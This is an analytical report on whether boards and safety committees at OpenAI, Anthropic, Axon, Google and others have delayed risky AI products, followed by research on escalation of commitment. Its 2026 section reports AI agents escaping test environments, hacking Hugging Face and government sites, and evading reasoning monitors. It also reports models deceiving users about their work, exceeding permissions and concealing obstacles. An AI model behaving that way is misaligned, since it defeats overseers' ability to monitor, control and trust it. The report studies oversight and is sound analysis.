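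OpenAI's new directors set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* that it would at first advise the board on the risks of powerful AI. Altman was a member until September, when the committee gained the authority to delay releases. The 2023 board could also have objected to a single model, but its members testified that they had not always heard about releases in time. OpenAI's leadership was to brief the SSC before major releases.

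OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviewed o1, but no public document through the end of 2025 shows that it delayed or changed that model or any other. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, refused to tell Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press whether it had ever done so. Kolter said that the committee's concerns included chatbots' effects on mental health, and that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware largely confirmed powers the committee already had. By then, it had therefore been able to intervene for more than a year.

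The best candidate for an intervention is OpenAI's delay of an open-weight model in July 2025. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, and run it on their own computers, so OpenAI could not recall it after release. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and did not know how long this would take, according to Silicon UK. It was the second delay in about a month. Aidan Clark, the vice president of research who led the project, said his team wanted a model it could be proud of "along every axis", which suggests that quality also mattered.

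OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, less than four weeks after Altman announced the delay. According to its safety report, staff had retrained the model to make it more dangerous in biology and cybersecurity. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability. These documents do not show who first asked for more time. The SSC may have requested the delay, but Altman and Clark could have decided on it without the committee.

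### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

Google announced an external council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise the company on questions such as facial recognition and fairness, but they had no power to stop a product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, and never brought it back. The company said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

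Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted longer. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so at that time. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much more ambitious plan than the one the board had rejected. The board had little notice of the announcement and publicly objected.

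Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project on 5 June, and nine of the board's twelve members announced their resignations the next day. The board's vote had not stopped Smith, so any influence the members had came from their public objections and their decision to leave. Outside critics were also attacking the plan, and the record does not show which of these pressures led him to pause it.

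Axon was not known to have put a Taser drone on sale by the end of 2025, but it did return to facial recognition. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on a watch list. Axon's ethics board had persuaded the company to hold off on facial recognition in 2019, but the board could not make the restriction permanent, and by 2025 most of the members who had recommended it had left.

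### Internal committees that refused products

Reuters reported in September 2021 that panels of executives and other senior staff at Google, Microsoft and IBM had blocked or restricted AI products.

In 2020 Google's cloud business considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend money to. A committee rejected the project after weeks of discussion because the system might reproduce biases about race and gender. Google decided to avoid similar work on creditworthiness until it had resolved the problem, and there is no public record of the project resuming. Google also blocked new features for detecting emotions in images, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures, but it kept an older tool that labelled faces as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise.

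Microsoft's reviewers restricted the release of software that could imitate a person's voice, but did not block it. The software could help people who had lost their speech, but it could also help fraudsters impersonate someone. Microsoft released it in 2021 only to customers it had approved, and required the consent of anyone whose voice was copied.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's AI ethics board, made up of its own staff, rejected a client's request for facial recognition that could detect fevers and face coverings. It judged that manual checks would intrude less on privacy. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. But in 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that IBM had agreed to build a biometric system for the UK government that would include face matching. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 policy,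 which it described as opposing mass surveillance rather than every use of the technology.

These refusals are better evidence of control than anything in OpenAI's public record, because Reuters could identify a proposed product and the body that turned it down or changed it. However, the accounts came from interviews with the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had little reason to volunteer cases in which executives had overruled a committee. The panels consisted largely of managers, so their decisions show that a company can restrain itself through an internal process, but not that independent directors can restrain its managers.

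### How the cases compare

| Case | Did the body know in time? | Could it refuse? | Did a refusal survive the reaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022: OpenAI's board | No, according to two directors | Yes | It made none |
| GPT-4 test in India: DSB | The test began without its approval | Its approval was required, but Microsoft did not wait | It made none |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023: DSB | Disputed | Unclear, if executives could exempt a model | None known |
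| Altman's dismissal, 2023: OpenAI's board | It knew enough to act against him | It could dismiss him | No, he returned within five days |
| Open-weight model, 2025: SSC | Unknown | Yes | The delay held, but the SSC's part is unknown |
| Google's external council, 2019 | It never met | No, it could only advise | It made none |
| Taser drone, 2022: Axon's ethics board | Yes for the police trial, barely for the school plan | No, it could only advise | Axon ignored the vote, then paused the project |
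| Google, Microsoft and IBM committees, 2020–21 | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though IBM later returned to face matching |

Only the internal committees clearly knew about a product, refused or restricted it, and kept that decision in force for some time. They also had the easiest task. When Google turns down one bank's project, it loses a contract, and few employees or investors will ever hear about it. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, were trying to remove the person their staff and largest investor were relying on.

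Delaying a single model should provoke less resistance than dismissing the chief executive, because employees keep their jobs and their boss, and investors may lose only a few weeks of revenue. OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model in 2025 led to no comparable revolt, but the company planned to give that model away, so waiting cost it little in direct sales. Before 2026, no board committee was publicly known to have held back an AI company's most valuable model against its executives' wishes.

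## Who made the decisions to delay models in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, delayed its most capable model and withheld that model's successor. Anthropic had already restricted access to one of its models. Both companies explained why they acted but said much less about who made the decisions, and no known public record shows that either company's board ordered a delay.

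### OpenAI's decisions from July to November

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Seven decisions about training or releasing models followed:

| Decision | When the public learned | Who explained it | Stated reason | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
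| Two-week pause in some training, begun by 4 August | 18 August | OpenAI as "we"; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible capabilities | Delayed research; no total published |
| Delay of Astra, 7 August | Same day | OpenAI as "we" | Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | Unknown, because the planned release date was unclear |
| Restart of a large training run, 28 August | 1 September | OpenAI as "we" | New security requirements in place | Extra computing for monitoring |
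| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Same day | OpenAI as "we"; Greg Brockman, president | Safeguards sufficient, in OpenAI's judgement | Checks that sometimes interrupt legitimate work |
| Second training pause, 25 September | Same day | An unsigned statement | Agents exceeding their instructions | No figure published |
| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | Model overstepped its permissions and misreported its work | A launch planned for October |
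| Release of GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November | On release | OpenAI as "we" | Alignment results mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's | Unknown |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI revealed the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, its staff had already described a slowdown in testing, and one of them, Michael Dalton, spoke of "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

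OpenAI never said when the slowdown began, as TechSpot (2026) pointed out. But on 18 August the company described the two-week pause as over, so the pause must have started by 4 August.

The cost of the pause is also unclear. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) cited experts who separately estimated the computing cost of investigating the incident at $4 million to $15 million. Neither estimate includes revenue OpenAI might have lost by finishing its models later.

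OpenAI delayed Astra after a more definite finding. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

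By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In another test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, two days after publicly describing its largest planned run as still on hold.

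Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the delay was announced. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman called it a "generational leap". One of the risks had grown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway, citing Astra's better conduct in other tests and the monitoring the company had added.

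Three weeks later OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. On Friday 25 September it disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, and it announced the pause within hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI, in its incident report, linked the pause to a later incident in which a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September.

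This pause did not apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relayed reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI therefore decided separately not to release that model, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had deceived users about what it had done more often than its predecessor, started tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Jain told CBS News that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up too easily but more likely to exceed its authority.

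By withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI lost a launch just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. The company's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault, but it did not publish a comparable score to show how much worse that model had been.

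### The people on record

In its announcements, OpenAI usually says only that "we" took these steps, without naming who approved them. It can also be unclear who wrote an announcement. TechSpot attributed passages from the 18 August announcement to Sam Altman, while OpenAI's own page lists the company as the author. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood its models' capabilities, which explains the policy but doesn't establish that he ordered the pause. Jain explained on the record why GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, but is not on record as having made the final decision.

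In its first disclosure of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" and regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on them. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting its review with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On 28 July, OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the committee and its internal Safety Advisory Group.

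The committee was therefore better informed than OpenAI's directors had been about ChatGPT's launch. But the public statements establish only that it received briefings and had a supervisory role in the review, not that it ordered a delay. According to the company, the controls were already going into place when it briefed the committee about them. OpenAI's technical report also describes response teams reporting regularly to executive leadership. The committee may have privately demanded a longer pause or stricter conditions, but the public would not know because its work is confidential.

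There is even less evidence about who made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. None of the press reports of 28 and 29 September on the decision mentions the committee having a role in it, and Jackson called it "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI had acted without any outside authority. Executives could have made the decision alone, or the committee could have insisted on it and let them announce it.

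### Was the first pause a reaction to Hugging Face?

When OpenAI announced its new safeguards on 18 August, it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Forlini reported that the incident had underscored the urgency, but the company also pointed to Astra. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, however, OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, told reporters that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again.

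OpenAI's chronology supports Glaese. The company stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using internet-connected tools "immediately following" the incident. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published eight days after the briefing, lists delays to the company's most advanced training runs among its responses to the incident. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the incident to harden its infrastructure.

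The statement to reporters is true on a narrower reading. It concerned the safeguards, and some of these, such as universal monitoring of Astra, followed from the August finding about that model. OpenAI had also published plans for safer long-running agents the same week it disclosed the incident. So the safeguards had several origins, but the first training pause was at least partly a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

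### Four explanations and the dates

OpenAI's safety framework explains the delay of Astra well. The company reached its formal finding on the night of 6 August, announced it the next day and slowed development, as the framework required, according to Axios. The framework explains the two-week pause less well, because the pause had begun by 4 August, before the finding. OpenAI was evaluating Astra at the time, and worrying early results might have contributed.

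The framework's capability thresholds do not obviously explain what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra either. OpenAI had already released one Critical model. Jain's objections were about whether the new model stayed within its permissions and described its work honestly, and the "bar" Jain mentioned matches no threshold the company identified. This leaves room for judgement about how much deception is too much, so it matters more who made that judgement.

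Staff concerns better explain that decision. Beaumont writes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI acted on concerns its researchers had voiced. But the researchers ran the tests, so their concerns arrived together with the test results. Executives might have withheld the model even if the same results had come from an outside laboratory.

OpenAI released Astra despite concerns among its staff. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, describes Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at the company, as one of the louder internal voices of concern about the model and the difficulty of monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI disclosed that problem when it released the model. Employees also pressed for a slower pace across the industry. Korbak's colleague Jasmine Wang said that 1,386 people, including her, had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development,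 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of the staff of leading laboratories. OpenAI used the petition's term when it described its pause as "pacing", which suggests that executives were paying attention, though they could have borrowed the word to describe something they had already decided.

Outside scrutiny is less likely to have caused the earliest measures. OpenAI began stopping the tests involved on 19 and 20 July, before the public knew that its models were responsible. Demands from security researchers and executives grew only after the disclosure on 21 July. These demands probably affected what OpenAI published more than what it stopped. Brockman avoided questions about the incident at a press event on 23 July. The next day, OpenAI promised a full technical report, which it released on 26 August.

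Outside pressure on OpenAI had grown by September. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, and the company also faced criticism over access to Australian health data. These disclosures could have hastened the second training pause. But the escape on 20 September also gave OpenAI an internal reason to stop, and outsiders don't have a timeline that would show which mattered more.

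OpenAI had already abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra when The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so that report cannot have caused the decision. OpenAI confirmed the story the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Jackson noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had published a critical report on 28 September about the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI is not known to have withdrawn GPT-6 Astra in response.

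Of the possible causes of the August decisions, government attention fits the dates least well. TechSpot wondered whether a threat that Senator Bernie Sanders posted on 10 August had influenced the slowdown. The two-week pause had already begun by then, and the Astra announcement had come three days earlier. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the model, which suggests that OpenAI made the decision itself.

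OpenAI could still have acted in anticipation of government action. The administration briefed selected companies that same week on a framework for evaluating models before release, and by 10 August members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). In September, the day before a White House meeting, OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. But President Trump had just told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", so executives hoping to please him had little reason to cancel a launch, although those worried about Congress had more reason to do so.

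### Anthropic and Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. It said it restricted access because the model was good at finding such flaws and writing programs to exploit them, which attackers could use as easily as defenders. The decision was made by management. In the safety report published with the model, Anthropic wrote that its safety framework had not required the restriction.

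Anthropic presented the choice as the company's and did not publicly say who made it. The most likely candidates are Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approved releases under the company's 2024 framework. There is no known public record of the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) taking part. When Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, Dianne Penn, a head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Her role suggests that product executives helped shape the release, but she may have been explaining a decision that others made.

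Anthropic's restriction is stronger evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's August delay, because it preceded the summer's incidents and Anthropic's own rules didn't require it. The restriction also had commercial advantages, since Anthropic could work with large customers and gain a reputation for caution while it prepared a version it could sell more widely. Restraint and commercial interest could both have motivated the decision.

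Anthropic later paused some work after incidents of its own. In July it had disclosed three cases in which its models took unauthorised actions during testing. According to Axios, the models had internet access by mistake, so they did not have to break out of their test environment as OpenAI's models had. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that on 1 September Anthropic revealed it had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and halted riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) noted that OpenAI was the only leading laboratory to have revealed such a pause before Anthropic. The public therefore learned of Anthropic's pauses weeks after they began, when most of the training had already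 resumed and it was too late to object to the timing or conditions of the restart.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni, within about a week of withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident with the research organisation Redwood Research.

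OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, thezvi reported, but it has not published what the information was or who received it.

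The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property, which he took the company to be implying. The three had also written that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

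Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in employees who criticized it less. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished a serious breach or used a minor one as a pretext. The timing also does not connect the dismissals to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had withheld for reasons similar to those its safety researchers were raising.

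On 8 October the three sent a letter to the SSC. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and to let researchers speak openly with outside safety organisations, with clear rules on how employees could do so. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. thezvi argued that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant to comply.

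The letter went to the committee because the committee depends on people like those who wrote it. Directors do not run tests themselves, so they need employees and outside evaluators to check what executives tell them. If employees think that talking to an evaluator may get them fired, neither the evaluator nor the directors will hear their concerns. According to thezvi, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board.

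Important information can also stop well below the board without anyone hiding it. OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face incident describe such a case. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, the leaders responsible for responding did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication, so they could not have explained it to any committee they briefed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had reached the internet again.

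Outside evaluators can supply some of the information directors lack, but only as far as the company lets them. OpenAI gave METR's staff and a Redwood Research employee six days in its offices, and METR based its report on the material it could see there, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Evaluators who reported directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could give directors an account that executives had not filtered, but they would still need employees willing to tell them where to look.

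OpenAI has since begun rewriting its rules for such incidents, including who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. When its monitoring system raises the most severe kind of alert, the safety, security and research staff on duty must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A board committee could not meet that quickly, so its members will hear about a pause afterwards, and they will hear about a decision to continue only if someone thinks it is worth reporting.

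## Do boards in other industries stop failing or dangerous projects sooner?

Banks, drug companies and manufacturers leave better records of failing projects than AI developers do, because they have to report bad loans, clinical trials and recalls. These records suggest that companies give up on failing projects more readily after a change of leadership. There is less evidence that a board can make the executives who started a project more willing to give it up.

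### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. Continuing a losing project is not always a mistake. If a company has spent $10 million on a product that needs another $4 million and will then earn $6 million, it should finish the product, because it will lose $8 million overall instead of the $10 million it would lose by stopping. If the product will earn only $3 million, the company should stop. The $10 million is gone either way and should not affect the choice.

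If the $6 million product also has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, the expected harm is $5 million, which turns a $2 million gain from finishing into an expected loss of $3 million. But the company may not have to pay for all of that harm, so finishing could still be profitable for its owners.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the experiment that began this field, Staw had 240 business students play a financial executive at a struggling company. Some students chose which of two divisions would receive an extra $10 million for research and development, and briefly justified their choice. The others read that another executive had already chosen. All of them then saw later results for both divisions, which showed that the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two.

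*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had chosen a division themselves gave it an average of 64.8% of the new money, or about $13 million, if it had done badly, but only 46% if it had done well. The tendency was weaker among students who had inherited someone else's choice. A common explanation is that people who chose the failing division want to prove they were right, and more money might still rescue it.

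Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that the students did not have enough information to tell which division would use the money better. Staw's result therefore shows that responsibility affected the decision, but not that it made the decision worse.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried to reproduce the result, using Staw's case materials but changing the investment to advertising or product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves. The table shows how much of the $20 million they put into that choice, depending on whether they saw five years or five quarters of results.

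| Experiment | Participants | Share after bad results | Share after good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw: research and development | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, five years | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, five years, repeated | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, five quarters | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising in New Zealand, five years | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising in New Zealand, five quarters | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
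| Product design, five years | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, five quarters | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Across the seven later comparisons, the simple average was 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Only two of the seven showed a difference in the same direction as Staw's, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Armstrong and colleagues had no group that inherited someone else's choice, so they could not test whether responsibility matters. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, included such a group, and their 365 Polish-speaking participants simply put more money into the more promising division. However, the researchers had dropped the written justification, which may have helped produce the original effect, since people may stick with a choice more if they had to defend it.

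Other attempts have given Staw's result more support. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the first investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for the original result. Responsibility for a choice probably causes escalation in some conditions, but the effect is too unreliable to assume that every executive who approved a product will keep backing it.

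### Which kinds of accountability help?

Accountability could make escalation worse, because an executive who expects to be blamed for a failure has another reason to hope the project recovers. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of preventing escalation. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker, setting minimum targets in advance and requiring a change of policy if they were missed, and judging people on how they decided instead of on the result. AI developers' safety frameworks set similar targets when they specify test results that require a halt.

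Under outcome accountability, a board judges executives by the results of their decisions, so it would penalise an executive for a launch that caused harm. Under process accountability, it judges how they decided, and after the same launch would ask what evidence the executive had examined and how objections were handled. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes a possible reason why process accountability helps. People who fear punishment for a bad result may become stressed and think rigidly, while people who know that a defensible procedure will protect them can safely look at unwelcome evidence.

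The effect on escalation has not held up well. Researchers repeated Simonson and Staw's experiment as closely as they could, then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability and more participants. They found no effect of either kind of accountability in either experiment.

Even a reliable laboratory effect might not carry over to companies. Patil and colleagues note that participants in these experiments usually do not know which procedures their evaluators prefer, so they have to think about what a reasonable critic would accept. Executives generally do know, so they can complete the approved risk assessment, collect the required signatures and continue with a bad project. Accountability for outcomes makes this harder and can also push people to find better methods than the official ones.

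Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on accountability and concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. They try to anticipate objections from several directions. People who know what the audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence.

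These conditions are hard to meet. Philip Tetlock, the review's co-author, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) used a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies and found that accountability could lead managers to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

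A board that reviews an AI model shortly before launch meets few of these conditions. By then, executives have paid for the training and may have promised the model to customers. They probably also know the directors' views and can tailor the briefing to them. Directors would have a better chance of changing the executives' thinking if they asked for an explanation before training began and again before anyone set a launch date.

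A wider audience may even reward persistence. In experiments with several thousand people, observers entrusted 29% more money to decision-makers who had persisted with a failing course of action than to those who had not, apparently because they saw persistence as a sign of trustworthiness. An executive who abandons a product may therefore look unreliable to customers and investors, even if that was the right decision.

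### Replacing the person who made the decision

If responsibility causes escalation, a new manager should find it easier to give up on a predecessor's mistakes. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) tested this with nine years of data from 132 California banks. They examined whether the departure of senior managers predicted later provisions and write-offs. Provisions are sums a bank sets aside for loans that may fail, and write-offs are loans it accepts it will not recover.

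Turnover among a bank's senior managers predicted both provisions for bad loans and write-offs. Because bad loans might have caused the managers to leave, the researchers also tested the reverse and found that provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover. This makes reverse causation less likely, but a third factor, such as pressure from a regulator, could still have led a bank both to replace managers and to recognise its losses.

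Michael Weisbach's *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions* (1995) found a similar pattern in large acquisitions. Around the time their chief executive changed, companies were more likely to sell an acquired business at a loss or after the press had judged it unprofitable. This was true whether the chief executive had resigned, possibly because of poor results, or retired at a normal age. The retirements are more useful evidence because a company's troubles are less likely to explain both the departure and the sale.

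Boards appoint and dismiss chief executives. In *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (1988), Weisbach found that poor performance was more closely linked to a chief executive's resignation when outsiders dominated the board than when insiders did. Outside directors may therefore end failing projects sooner by replacing the chief executive who defends them, even if the board never votes on the projects themselves.

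People may also report problems more honestly when they expect a successor. One multinational bank moved its loan officers to different clients every three years. Its officers reported more accurately, and gave more bad news, when they expected to hand a client over. Hiding a problem is riskier when a colleague will soon read the file and has no reason to protect the person who wrote it.

Laboratory evidence for replacing the decision-maker is weaker. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt of whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and classes its result as mixed. The effect may be stronger in real companies, where managers have reputations and careers at stake, than in a short experiment. Or new managers may write off old projects for a different reason.

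### Do new executives just want better results later?

A new chief executive can blame losses on the previous one, but only for a while. Recognising as many losses as possible in the first year, which accountants call "taking a big bath", makes later years look better. In *Earnings Management and Nonroutine Executive Changes* (1993), Susan Pourciau found that after unplanned leadership changes, incoming executives made accounting choices that lowered profits in the year of the change and raised them the next year.

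This rival explanation predicts much of what Staw and colleagues found in California. A new manager who sees clearly that a loan is bad will write it off, but so will one who wants next year's results to look better by comparison. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether the loans written off were really worse than the ones the bank kept.

*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, by Sarkar and colleagues, examined Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age, so the banks' performance could not have caused the departures. The successors still raised provisions for bad loans and reduced lending, and the banks' share prices fell afterwards. The researchers also concluded that "evergreening", in which a bank lends more to a struggling borrower to hide a bad loan, could not explain the results. Because persisting with a failing project would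 often take this form in a bank, the finding suggests that the successors were not simply correcting their predecessors' refusal to give up on bad loans.

Accounting choices are less likely to explain changes in the business itself. In *CEO Investment Cycles* (2016), Pan, Wang and Weisbach found that American companies sell off more early in a chief executive's tenure and invest more later, so that both assets and employment grow. They think this happens because chief executives gain influence over their boards and then invest too much. This interpretation supports the idea that long-serving executives are harder to stop, but more because of their power than because they want to justify earlier choices.

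Both explanations are probably partly right. The Indian evidence is a good reason not to assume that every write-off corrected a mistake. But Weisbach found that companies sold acquisitions the press already considered unprofitable, which suggests that some of the discarded projects were poor.

A new chief executive's motives matter less to people whom an AI product might hurt than to shareholders. Withdrawing a dangerous chatbot stops it from doing further harm, even if the new chief executive only wanted to embarrass the old one. But the same motive could lead the new chief executive to cancel an expensive safety programme, because it was also the predecessor's project and its benefits might not appear for years.

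### Companies with only one promising drug

Replacing the chief executive may not help if the company has nothing else to sell. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared established companies with younger ones that had not yet developed a successful drug.

The younger companies were more likely than the established ones to move a drug from Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, to Phase II trials, which look for signs that it works. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach the larger Phase III trials or win approval. If they had moved more drugs forward because they had better candidates, these later results should have been at least as good as the established companies' results.

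The pattern was stronger among younger companies with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, while managers with several candidates could drop a weak one and work on another. Shareholders might have preferred to get the remaining money back, but returning it would have ended the managers' jobs. Cash let the managers continue without persuading new investors that the drug was worth pursuing.

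This can happen even if no one misjudges the evidence. A manager might know that a drug has a 10% chance of success and still prefer that chance to closing the company. A board could correct the problem only if its directors were willing to close the company or could move the staff to another project.

### Boards and product recalls

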